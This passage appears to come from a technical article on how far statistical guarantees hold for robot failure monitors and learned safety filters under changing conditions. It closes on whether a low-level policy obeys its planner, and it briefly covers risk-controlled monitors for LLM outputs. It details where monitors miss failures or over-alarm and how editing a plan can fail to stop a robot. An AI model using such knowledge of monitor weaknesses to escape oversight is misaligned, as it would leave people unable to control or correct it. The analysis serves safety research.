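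The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally probable. Suppose each successful run's highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the threshold is about 0.95. The family then changes the light bulbs, and the new lighting adds 0.2 to every score without affecting the robot's work. A run now sets off the alarm if its highest score under the old bulbs would have been above 0.75, so false alarms rise from 5% to about 25%. More calibration runs under the old bulbs wouldn't help, because the new run would still tend to rank higher than the old ones.

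### What a bound on false alarms leaves out

This kind of calibration uses only successful runs, so it doesn't measure how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that flagged 5% of runs at random would satisfy the 5% bound on false alarms but catch only 5% of failures.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the robot fails, so the bound alone doesn't determine it. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and the monitor catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successes. In 10,000 runs, it would raise 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of alarms would be real.

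| Outcome without intervention | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (100 runs) | 95 | 5 |
| Success (9,900 runs) | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real. With the new light bulbs and a false-alarm rate of 25%, that share would fall to under 4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be slightly below 1%. The required rate falls as the policy improves. If only one run in 1,000 fails, it is about 0.1%, and calibrating for that takes at least 1,000 or so successful runs.

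### When the scene changes

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. Of the several scores compared, the best overall came from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into ordinary random noise. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's output values, some of which tend to be too large for ordinary noise when the observation is unfamiliar.

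A score that is normal during a grasp may be alarming while the arm is only moving through the air. FAIL-Detect therefore uses functional conformal prediction, which gives each moment its own threshold. Some of the calibration runs supply the average score at each moment and a measure of how much it varies. For each of the other runs, the algorithm finds the moment when the score is furthest above average, measured in units of that variation. The conformal quantile of these values, h, then sets the threshold at time t:

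threshold(t) = average(t) + h × variation(t).

With h = 3, the threshold is 3.5 at a moment with an average of 2 and a variation of 0.5, and 7 at a moment with an average of 4 and a variation of 1. Because h is calculated from only the worst moment of each run, the 5% bound covers the whole run.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as passing a hammer from one arm to another, and on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Using the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. On one simulated task, the noise-based score took 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, which compares successive batches of plans, took 1.45 seconds.

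In simulation, thresholds set on undisturbed runs still worked well when the camera jumped up by 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the real robot, the researchers either crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or used a green cleaning towel that the policy had never seen. Most scores did worse with these thresholds under the changed conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs were often slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Operators may want to know about such runs, but an alarm that sounds in nearly every run doesn't help them decide which ones to stop.

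They also tried recalibrating in each new setting, which requires successful runs there. They had 17 for the crumpled towel and used 13 to set h. By the ranking argument, 13 runs can't support a bound below 1 in 14, or about 7%, so the 5% target had no strict guarantee. Somebody also has to watch the robot while it collects these runs, and it failed about 40% of the time with the crumpled towel.

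### When the task changes

A general-purpose robot often receives new instructions, and nobody can collect calibration runs for each one. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector meant to work on tasks it was not trained on. A small network takes the internal features of a vision-language-action model as input and is trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks. This approach relies on failures having something in common inside the policy, whatever the task. With one policy, the features from failed runs of different simulated tasks clustered in the same region.

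The detector did not train on some of the test tasks. In simulation, the better of its two versions reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on these unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real arm with 13 tasks, its AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unseen ones, still the best of any method tested.

The researchers also set thresholds on familiar tasks and measured false alarms on unseen ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. None of the alternative detectors met the target consistently either. The researchers still recommend conformal prediction as a principled way to choose a threshold, and argue that missed failures can be much worse than false alarms. That is reasonable, but on unseen tasks the target adjusts the detector's sensitivity without bounding its false-alarm rate.

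Thresholds can also become too high. *SAFECAST* tested the same kind of detector on a real arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. It reports the F1 score, which is low if few alarms are real or few failures are caught. With the policy π0 and a 10% false-alarm target, F1 was only 0.17, which implies that the detector missed roughly nine failures in ten.

SAFECAST addresses this by including deliberately altered runs in the detector's training and calibration data, for example with extra objects on the table or paraphrased instructions. Averaged over targets from 10% to 90%, this raised F1 on the real arm from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for a related policy, π0-FAST. However, a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 on the same tests. Flagging every run gives a high F1 when most runs fail, but the comparison still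 shows how weak the π0 detector remained. Adding many more kinds of alteration generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and paraphrases.

Calibrating on a mix of conditions bounds the false-alarm rate only for the same conditions in the same proportions. Suppose half the kitchen robot's calibration runs took place under the old bulbs and half under the new ones. The threshold would rise to about 1.1, and the false-alarm rate would be 5% overall, but 10% under the new bulbs and zero under the old. The alarm would also miss failures under the old bulbs that scored below 1.1. A third kind of lighting could break the bound again.

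### Bounding missed failures as well

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, introduced VLA-TuG, a detector with bounds on false alarms and on failures it doesn't catch in time. This requires failed runs and a record of when each went wrong. Gemini, a vision-language model, marked the moment in the videos when the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. An alarm counts as early if it comes no later than that moment. The detector is trained only on the part of each failed run before that moment, so that it detects what leads to a failure and not just the aftermath.

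The threshold comes from Learn-then-Test, a procedure Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021. It accepts a candidate threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely for a threshold that missed at least one of the two targets. If no candidate passes, it returns none. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets, provided new runs resemble the calibration runs.

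The test is much stricter than ordinary conformal prediction. VLA-TuG uses 80 successful calibration runs and a 15% false-alarm target. With these settings, a threshold can pass only if at most three of the 80 runs set off an alarm, while ordinary conformal prediction would allow 11. This margin allows for calibration runs that are unrepresentative by chance, and it also helps if conditions change a little.

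Learn-then-Test belongs to a family of methods called risk control, which also works for language models. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues used risk control in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* to set an alarm threshold on a second model's assessment of a language model's output. This simple monitor was competitive with more advanced monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing, both on mathematical reasoning and on deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers.

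Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG 14 times on a simulated benchmark, each time leaving out some tasks or a whole skill, such as pushing a button. On familiar tasks, the targets for missed detections and false alarms both held whenever Learn-then-Test accepted a threshold. The abstract states that on unseen tasks, both bounds held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines, but the full results support a narrower claim. The baselines are ordinary and functional conformal prediction, two other ways to set the threshold that aim only to limit false alarms.

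| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Learn-then-Test gave a threshold | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held | False-alarm target held: ordinary conformal | False-alarm target held: functional conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
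| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The 86% is six of the seven cases in which Learn-then-Test gave a threshold, and it covers only the false-alarm target. In the other seven cases, it gave no threshold. The paper doesn't report how often both targets were met together, but the separate counts imply that this never happened in more than 75% of the accepted cases. The figure of at most 21% holds for ordinary conformal prediction at targets of 15% and above. The functional version reached 29% at the 15% target, and both versions did better than that at 10%, where Learn-then-Test never gave a threshold. The 14 cases overlap in their unseen tasks, so Podolinsky and colleagues treat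 these percentages as trends, not precise rates.

They also criticise ordinary conformal prediction for meeting its target in only 57 to 71% of cases on familiar tasks. That is roughly what one should expect, because the method only guarantees that the average rate will meet the target. The averages were close, at 14.2% for a target of 15% and 25.1% for a target of 25%.

Most of Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from its stricter test. With a 20% target, it averaged 15.5% false alarms and caught 37% of failures early. Ordinary conformal prediction did almost the same with a 10% target, averaging 15.6% false alarms and catching 35% of failures early. The comparison is rough because the Learn-then-Test figures cover only the seven cases in which it gave a threshold. Engineers could probably get much of the benefit by using ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter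 target, but they would lose the bound on missed failures and the warning, useful before deployment, that the data can't support the targets they want.

The guarantees are fairly weak. An alarm that went off at random at the start of 15% of runs would meet the first pair of targets, 15% false alarms and 15% early detection. The next pair, 20% false alarms and 35% early detection, implies that at least 71% of alarms are real, but only because about 58% of the runs in this benchmark fail. If 1% of runs failed, the same pair would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms are real.

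Calibration also can't make up for a poor underlying score. On a real arm with unseen tasks, VLA-TuG reached 26 and SAFE's detector reached 25 on the paper's measure of early detection, where 100 is perfect and random alarms at the start of runs would get 20.

### Correcting for the change

If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration runs. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. Each run's weight is the probability of its conditions in the new setting divided by their probability in the old one, and the threshold is a quantile of the weighted scores.

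Suppose 90 of 100 calibration runs took place in daylight and 10 in the evening, but the robot will now work half its time in the evening. Each evening run gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daylight run 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The threshold becomes less precise because it now depends heavily on ten runs. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted runs give about as much precision as 36 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that evening runs still produce the same distribution of scores as before. If no calibration runs took place in the evening, weighting cannot correct for the change.

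Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't require engineers to know what changed. For a monitor like the kitchen robot's, it adjusts the target after each successful run and uses the new value to set the next threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the long-run target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if run t set off a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. A false alarm therefore raises the threshold and a quiet run lowers it. Over T successful runs, the share with false alarms differs from α by at most

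(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

however conditions change. If α, α₁ and γ are all 0.05, this limit is 0.02 after 1,000 runs, so the false-alarm rate over those runs must be between 3% and 7%.

The method can meet this bound by switching the monitor off. With these numbers, a false alarm in the first run cuts the working target from 5% to 0.25%. But 99 calibration runs can't support a target below 1%, so the monitor raises no alarms during the next three successful runs and misses any failures in the meantime. The method also requires knowing which alarms were false. If every alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded, so a person has to let some flagged runs continue. Xu and colleagues mention adjusting the target during operation only as a possible improvement to FAIL-Detect.

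Alec Farid, Sushant Veer and Anirudha Majumdar proposed in 2021 to use the robot's own performance to detect a change. They train the policy with a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how badly it can do in new environments of the same kind. The method starts with a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies, and training turns it into another distribution, P. For each run, the robot draws a policy from P. One version of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

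expected cost ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)],

where N is the number of training environments and every cost is between 0 and 1. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution.

Suppose a robot fails in 5% of 1,000 training environments, the KL divergence is 10 nats and δ is 0.01. The bound on its failure rate is about 15%. If it fails in five of its first ten runs in a new home, that home is probably unlike the training environments, because a failure rate within the bound would produce five or more failures in ten runs less than 1% of the time. Farid and colleagues tested this approach on a grasping robot and on a drone avoiding obstacles, and detected harmful changes within a handful of trials.

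This approach ignores changes that don't affect the robot's performance, such as an unfamiliar tablecloth, so it avoids a common cause of false alarms in novelty detectors. But it detects a change only after the robot has performed poorly, in this example after five failed runs, which may have broken some glasses. It can also miss moderate changes. If the robot fails 12% of the time in a home, that is more than twice its failure rate in the training environments but still within the 15% bound.

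### When the change is unknown

A conformal threshold keeps a weaker bound if engineers can limit how much the scores change. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the highest score in a successful run. Then

false-alarm rate ≤ α + d.

The new light bulbs gave d = 0.2, and the false-alarm rate reached the full 25% that the formula allows. A factory with controlled lighting and a fixed set of parts might justify a small d. In an unfamiliar home, d could be as high as 1, and once it reaches 0.95 the formula allows a false alarm in every run.

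There is no similar bound on missed failures when the change is unknown, because a new kind of failure can produce the same scores as a success. Learn-then-Test limits missed failures only if the failures resemble those in its calibration data.

Adaptive conformal inference still controls the long-run rate of false alarms if somebody reports them, and a violated PAC-Bayes bound is still evidence that the environment has changed. But both need runs in the new conditions, so neither can protect the first run. A person should therefore supervise a robot's first runs in a new home. This would quickly reveal an alarm threshold that had become much too low. If the true false-alarm rate were still 5%, five or more false alarms would occur in only about one of every 400 sets of 20 successful runs. A threshold that had become too high would be harder to notice, because the only sign would be failures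 without an alarm.

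## Whether safety filters and proofs hold when perception is learned

A safety filter's proof applies in unfamiliar situations only if the filter receives the true state. A camera-based robot estimates that state with a neural network, which can also receive unfamiliar input.

Suppose the kitchen robot must never put a pan hotter than 100°C on a plastic tray. Two identical steel pans are on the hob, one at 20°C and the other at 200°C. A filter could enforce the rule with a thermometer, but if it has only a colour camera, it receives the same image of both pans and has to allow both or refuse both. If one pan in ten is hot, allowing every pan melts a tray one time in ten, while refusing every pan blocks nine safe placements for each dangerous one it prevents.

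### Proofs over a stated set of inputs

Engineers can try to prove facts about the network before anyone uses it. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, x), which is a straight line on either side of zero. A verifier can therefore split the network's behaviour into cases and solve each one with linear methods. Take a tiny network with two such units,

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between 0 and 3.

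Bounding the two terms separately only shows that y lies between −2 and 3. Splitting at x = 1 gives a tighter bound. Below 1, the second term is zero, so y = x. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves that y lies between 0 and 1 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, and the main skill in verification is ruling out large groups of them at once.

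In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied this approach to networks of that size from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and recommends a turn or no action. They proved, for example, that some of the networks never recommend "no action" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input that made a network break a different rule. These proofs about learned controllers assumed that the five numbers were correct.

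A controller that steers by camera is hard to verify because each image has thousands of numbers, and most combinations of them look like static. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues addressed this problem for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images from the aircraft's position and heading plus a few numbers for other variation. Joining the generator to the controller gave a single network with few enough inputs for existing tools to verify. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image the generator can produce. The proof doesn't cover a snow-covered runway if the generator never produces one, so the researchers also estimated statistically, without a proof, how well the generator covered plausible images.

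Verification tools have since become much stronger. They can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually show only that small changes to one given picture can't change the answer. Other researchers verify a compressed model of the machine instead. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, cite two recent examples. Reed and colleagues check temporal-logic rules on a finite approximation of a learned model, but they have to restrict the encoder, the network that compresses the observations, to a special mathematical form. Wu and colleagues found that some safety certificates that looked valid for a single state estimate failed across the range of states consistent with that estimate. The main obstacle for a home robot is still that nobody can specify the set of images a real kitchen could produce.

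### Filters that work on latent states

Some harms, such as sweets spilling out of a soft bag, are also hard to describe with an equation, even with perfect sensors. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) build a safety filter for such cases from recorded data in four steps.

The first step is to train a world model. Its encoder compresses camera images into a latent state z, and a second part predicts the next latent state for any action. For the bag of sweets, the training data were 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled. Next, people label the images in which sweets have already spilled, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to give the latent states of those images negative values.

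The third step is to compute a safety value, as in the reachability calculations for ordinary filters:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of the expected V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state. Suppose nothing has spilled, so ℓ is 0.8. Pulling the bag up sharply would lead to a state with value −0.5, and lowering it to one with value 0.6. The present value is then min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6. A latent state can contain hundreds of numbers or more, far too many for a grid, so reinforcement learning estimates V using runs that the world model predicts.

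Finally, the filter checks each proposed action and allows it if the predicted next state has a value above a threshold, which was 0.3 in the bag experiments. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest predicted safety. Here it would block the sharp pull and lower the bag.

The method detects danger before a failure is visible. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the outer blocks began to tip, and the classifier registered a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. In a simulated car task where the correct answer was known, the filter's safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where avoidance was possible, compared with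 246 for a version that received the true state.

Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed value would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The 20% of runs that still failed show how much weaker this assurance can be than the guarantee of an ordinary filter.

### What the encoder leaves out

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

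The researchers trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan every time, though at much more variable temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The model had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still could not infer how hot the wax was. Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while an infrared image removed 80%. A classifier using colour images reached 87% accuracy, mainly because most images were safe, but its balanced accuracy was 63%.

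Mootz and colleagues prove that in some cases improving the filter or monitor cannot help. In their construction, a hidden quantity that does not affect the latent state grows over time and can make the situation worse without limit. A safe run and an unsafe run can then have identical latent states and actions throughout, so any filter or monitor that receives only those inputs must treat them alike. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, they used an encoder that kept the pole's motion but dropped the cart's. Two carts with identical latent histories ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0 seconds.

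All three conditions matter. A pan taken off the hob cools, so a robot that knows how long ago it was removed can put an upper limit on its temperature without measuring it. A pan on the hob can't get hotter than the hob's maximum temperature, so a filter that assumed that maximum would be safe, but it would refuse every pan.

When a guarantee is possible, Mootz and colleagues show how much is lost. Let h be the true safety margin and φ the margin that the filter calculates from the latent state. Engineers choose one reference situation for each latent state and ensure that φ is no higher than the true margin there. Then

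h ≥ φ − D,

where D is the most that the true margin can fall below the reference among reachable situations with the same latent state. With the cold pan as the reference, φ can be 80 degrees. The hot pan looks the same and is 180 degrees hotter, so D is 180 and the guaranteed margin is −100 degrees, which is no protection. If an infrared camera limited the difference between indistinguishable pans to 3 degrees, the guaranteed margin would be 77.

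Errors in the world model's predictions can also let φ itself fall to −Lγ/α, where γ is the largest prediction error, L measures how steeply φ changes, and α is the rate in the barrier condition. Earlier work had concentrated on this effect, but a small prediction error is little evidence that D is small. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 ordinary encoders for the cart and 30 that also had to preserve its position. The second group had slightly larger prediction errors on average, but its median estimate of D was 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary encoders. With these estimates, the formula left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 position-preserving encoders and none of the ordinary ones. The estimates came from sampled runs, so they don't certify any of the encoders.

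### When the world model is wrong

A world model can also be wrong about things the camera does show. In one simulation, a model that had no data on a car entering a forbidden area predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, propose treating such predictions as failures. Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measures the networks' disagreement u in a way that discounts ordinary randomness. Conformal calibration on familiar runs sets a threshold ε. The method then replaces the classifier's output with

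min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant, and calculates the safety value as before. High disagreement therefore counts as a failure even if the predicted state looks safe. The filter also avoids states from which the robot couldn't help entering such a region later, whereas a monitor would only raise an alarm on arrival.

Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

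| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Time the filter was in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without disagreement | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with randomness counted as uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but it intervened often. When the researchers replayed 50 failed attempts on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain latent filter. The calibration limits only how often the method mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues say it gives no formal guarantee for the whole system.

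Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction, as they did about the mug's reflection. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this with a simulated car on a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle before the disagreement reached its threshold.

Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius, through the adaptive conformal method described earlier, and caps that radius at a maximum. The filter then acts on the lowest safety value within the radius of the next predicted state. If the predicted state has a value of 0.6 but the lowest value within the radius is 0.1, the filter uses 0.1. On the slippery patch, the errors rose at once and the car turned away in time.

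Cao and Bansal also made 480 runs with a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They compared four filters on replays of successful and failed attempts. When the world model received images ten frames late, the best alternative rescued half as many failed attempts as the new method. In simulations with a changed world model, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new method, but it often stalled.

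The theorem behind the method limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius. This is much weaker than limiting accidents, because a single bad step can throw the tomato on the floor. With the settings for the real arm, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 75% that errors exceed the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For 100 steps, or about seven seconds, that limit is 62%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts only after errors appear and has no formal safety guarantee. It wouldn't help with the two pans either, because a model that leaves out temperature can predict the next latent state perfectly.

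### A probabilistic guarantee from pixels

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a guarantee by building the safety limit into the planner. The planner chooses a path through latent space and a controller that corrects deviations from it. It then calculates a tube around the path that contains every latent state the robot could reach if each prediction error stayed within a calibrated bound. It looks for a plan whose whole tube stays close to the training data and inside the region that a classifier labels safe.

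Under the theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5% and T is 40, the allowed risk is 0.125% per step, which requires at least 799 calibration transitions.

The theorem assumes that errors during operation resemble those in the calibration data. This is doubtful when a planner chooses the actions, since the planner may favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The error bounds calculated along the planned path must also cover the states that the robot actually reaches, and the linear approximation behind the tube must be accurate enough. The theorem concerns only the latent state, so whether the tube is physically safe depends on the classifier, which has its own calibrated error rate and can't separate the two pans if the encoder doesn't.

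In simulation, the tube made a large difference. The table gives the share of runs that obeyed the safety rule, with about 35 runs for each method and task.

| Rule | No safety limit | Latent filter | Planner without tube | Planner with tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a joint out of a range of angles | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a gripper below 9 cm | 0% | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 54% | 37% | 69% | 100% |

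Nath and colleagues implemented the latent filter themselves, using Nakamura and colleagues' method, so its poor results may partly reflect how they set it up. A perfect score in 35 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. They also ran the rope task on real robot arms, but only with the planner that had no safety limit.

### How much caution an encoder forces

Calibration can keep a filter that uses a poor latent state from accepting many unsafe actions, but the filter may then refuse many safe ones. In another test by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They calibrated two filters to allow about 12% of spills, and both allowed 14%. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with a touch sensor allowed pouring 60% of the time, while the filter with only a camera allowed it 18% of the time.

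Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse to block unsafe ones. They group recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar commands. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To refuse every recorded unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least that share of the safe ones.

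For example, suppose the kitchen robot has put down 1,000 pans, 100 of them hot. All the hot pans came from the hob, as did 600 of the 900 cold ones. The other 300 came from the cupboard. If the camera distinguishes only the cupboard from the hob, the 600 cold pans from the hob fall in the same cell as the hot ones, so the overlap is 600/900, or 67%. If an infrared camera leaves only ten cold pans in the same cell as hot ones, the overlap falls to about 1%.

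The experiment used a simulated ball in a maze, with a block that appeared only in the camera image. The researchers compared safety filters based on three latent states: the planner's ordinary one, one trained jointly to predict safety, and one from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Result | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
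|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because they used trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. But the experiment used one maze, and the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's.

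The result for hazards due to the block is the most worrying. The filter on the planner's latent state met its target of missing at most 2% of hazards overall, but it missed 15% of those that its encoder had failed to represent. If hot pans made up 20 of every 1,000 hazards in a kitchen, a filter could miss all of them and still meet the 2% target.

### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

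Supporters of learned filters can reply that the alternative is often no filter, because an ordinary filter can't enforce a rule against spilling if nobody can write the rule down. The measured benefits are also substantial and growing. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train a filter against an adversary that picks the worst next state from a calibrated set of plausible ones. This prepares the robot for unseen factors, such as how much oil is on the spatula it uses to slide an egg onto a plate. On a real arm, the filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. It could also make a robot cautious about both pans if the training data included hot ones, because the model's predictions would then include both outcomes.

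This reply is a good argument for adding a learned filter, but not for removing other protection. If the failure rate fell from 44% to 13% and the owner then used the robot four times as often, 44 failures in 100 runs would become 52 in 400. A filter can also intervene without helping, as when the colour-camera filter left the wax on the hotplate. Engineers can keep ordinary limits on speed and force, which sensors measure directly, and use the learned filter for harms that those limits don't cover.

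### From a measured reduction to a bound

Repeated runs already give a statistical bound on the failure rate under the conditions of the test. UNISafe failed in 20% of 1,000 runs, so we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is at most about 22% for the same simulated task, policy and range of starting positions.

For a bound to hold whatever the policy proposes, engineers would have to state the range of conditions it covers and limit how much safety can vary between situations with the same latent state. They would also have to limit the prediction errors with the filter switched on, because its interventions lead to new states. Finally, they would need to check the fallback and the safety value, which comes from reinforcement learning, across the whole permitted region.

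The variation between indistinguishable situations is the easiest of these to start testing. Engineers could put thermometers in a few hundred pans, find pairs with nearly identical latent states, and record the largest temperature difference within a pair. One pair that differed by 180 degrees would show that the filter can't enforce the rule. Small differences would support a bound only for pans and kitchens like those in the test.

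If a sensor can measure a harm, adding the sensor is simpler. If a thermometer in the gripper is accurate to within 3 degrees, the filter can refuse any pan that reads above 97°C. This limit doesn't depend on the camera or the world model, and an inspector can check the thermometer in boiling water.

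## Whether the low-level policy does what the plan says

No sensor directly measures whether a robot is about to do the right thing. Robots that plan in steps seem to offer a way to check, because the planner writes down each step before the arm moves. A person or a program could read "pick up the laptop" and delete that step before the robot acts on it. Deleting the step prevents the action only if the low-level policy, which produces the movements, depends on the plan. Several research groups have tested whether it does by changing the plan and watching what the robot does.

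### Why training doesn't make the plan matter

In many hierarchical systems, the low-level policy receives the camera images and the user's overall goal as well as the plan. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026), for example, the language model Astra writes each subtask, and a version of π0.5 carries it out using the subtask, the images and the overall goal.

A policy can learn to predict the demonstrator's actions from its other inputs and ignore its plan, much as policies in benchmark tests learned to ignore their instructions. The planner derives the plan from the same images and goal that the policy receives, so the plan often adds little information that the policy couldn't infer from them.

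Suppose the kitchen robot learns from 1,000 recorded movements. In 980 of them, the scene and the instruction leave only one sensible object to pick up next. In the other 20, the operator could have taken either a mug or a plate, and only the plan specifies which. A policy that ignores the plan and guesses in those 20 cases still predicts the right object about 990 times. Using the plan would raise its accuracy from 99% to 100%, so training only weakly favors using it.

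### Erasing the waypoints

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (September 2026), Xie, Ma and colleagues measured how much one low-level policy depended on its plan. They adapted π0.5 into a two-level system. The planner writes up to seven waypoints, each with a target arm position, a command to open or close the gripper, and a number of time steps. A smaller network, the action expert, turns each waypoint into movements. It also receives the images and the instruction.

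The action expert starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a movement, so the same inputs produce slightly different movements each time. Xie and colleagues used this natural variation as a yardstick. Their sensitivity measure is

S(δ) = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖,

where π is the action expert's output, q the target position, δ a change to it, and ε and ε′ two draws of the noise. All other inputs stay fixed. If S is 100%, changing the target alters the movement as much as redrawing the noise does.

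Their other measure, utility, is the drop in the success rate when they erase the targets:

U = success rate with the original plan − success rate with the targets erased.

Erasing a target meant replacing it with the arm's position at the start of the movement. The altered plan was in effect an instruction for the arm to stay where it was, but it still contained the gripper commands and the timing.

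| Change to the inputs | Effect on the movement, relative to redrawing the noise |
|---|---|
| Target erased | 0.6% |
| Four steps added to the duration | 19% |
| Instruction swapped | 158% |
| Main camera image swapped | 281% |

Erasing the targets also left the robot's success rate unchanged at 91.0% over 500 long simulated tasks, so U was zero. A supervisor could not have stopped this robot by erasing its targets.

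### Making the targets matter

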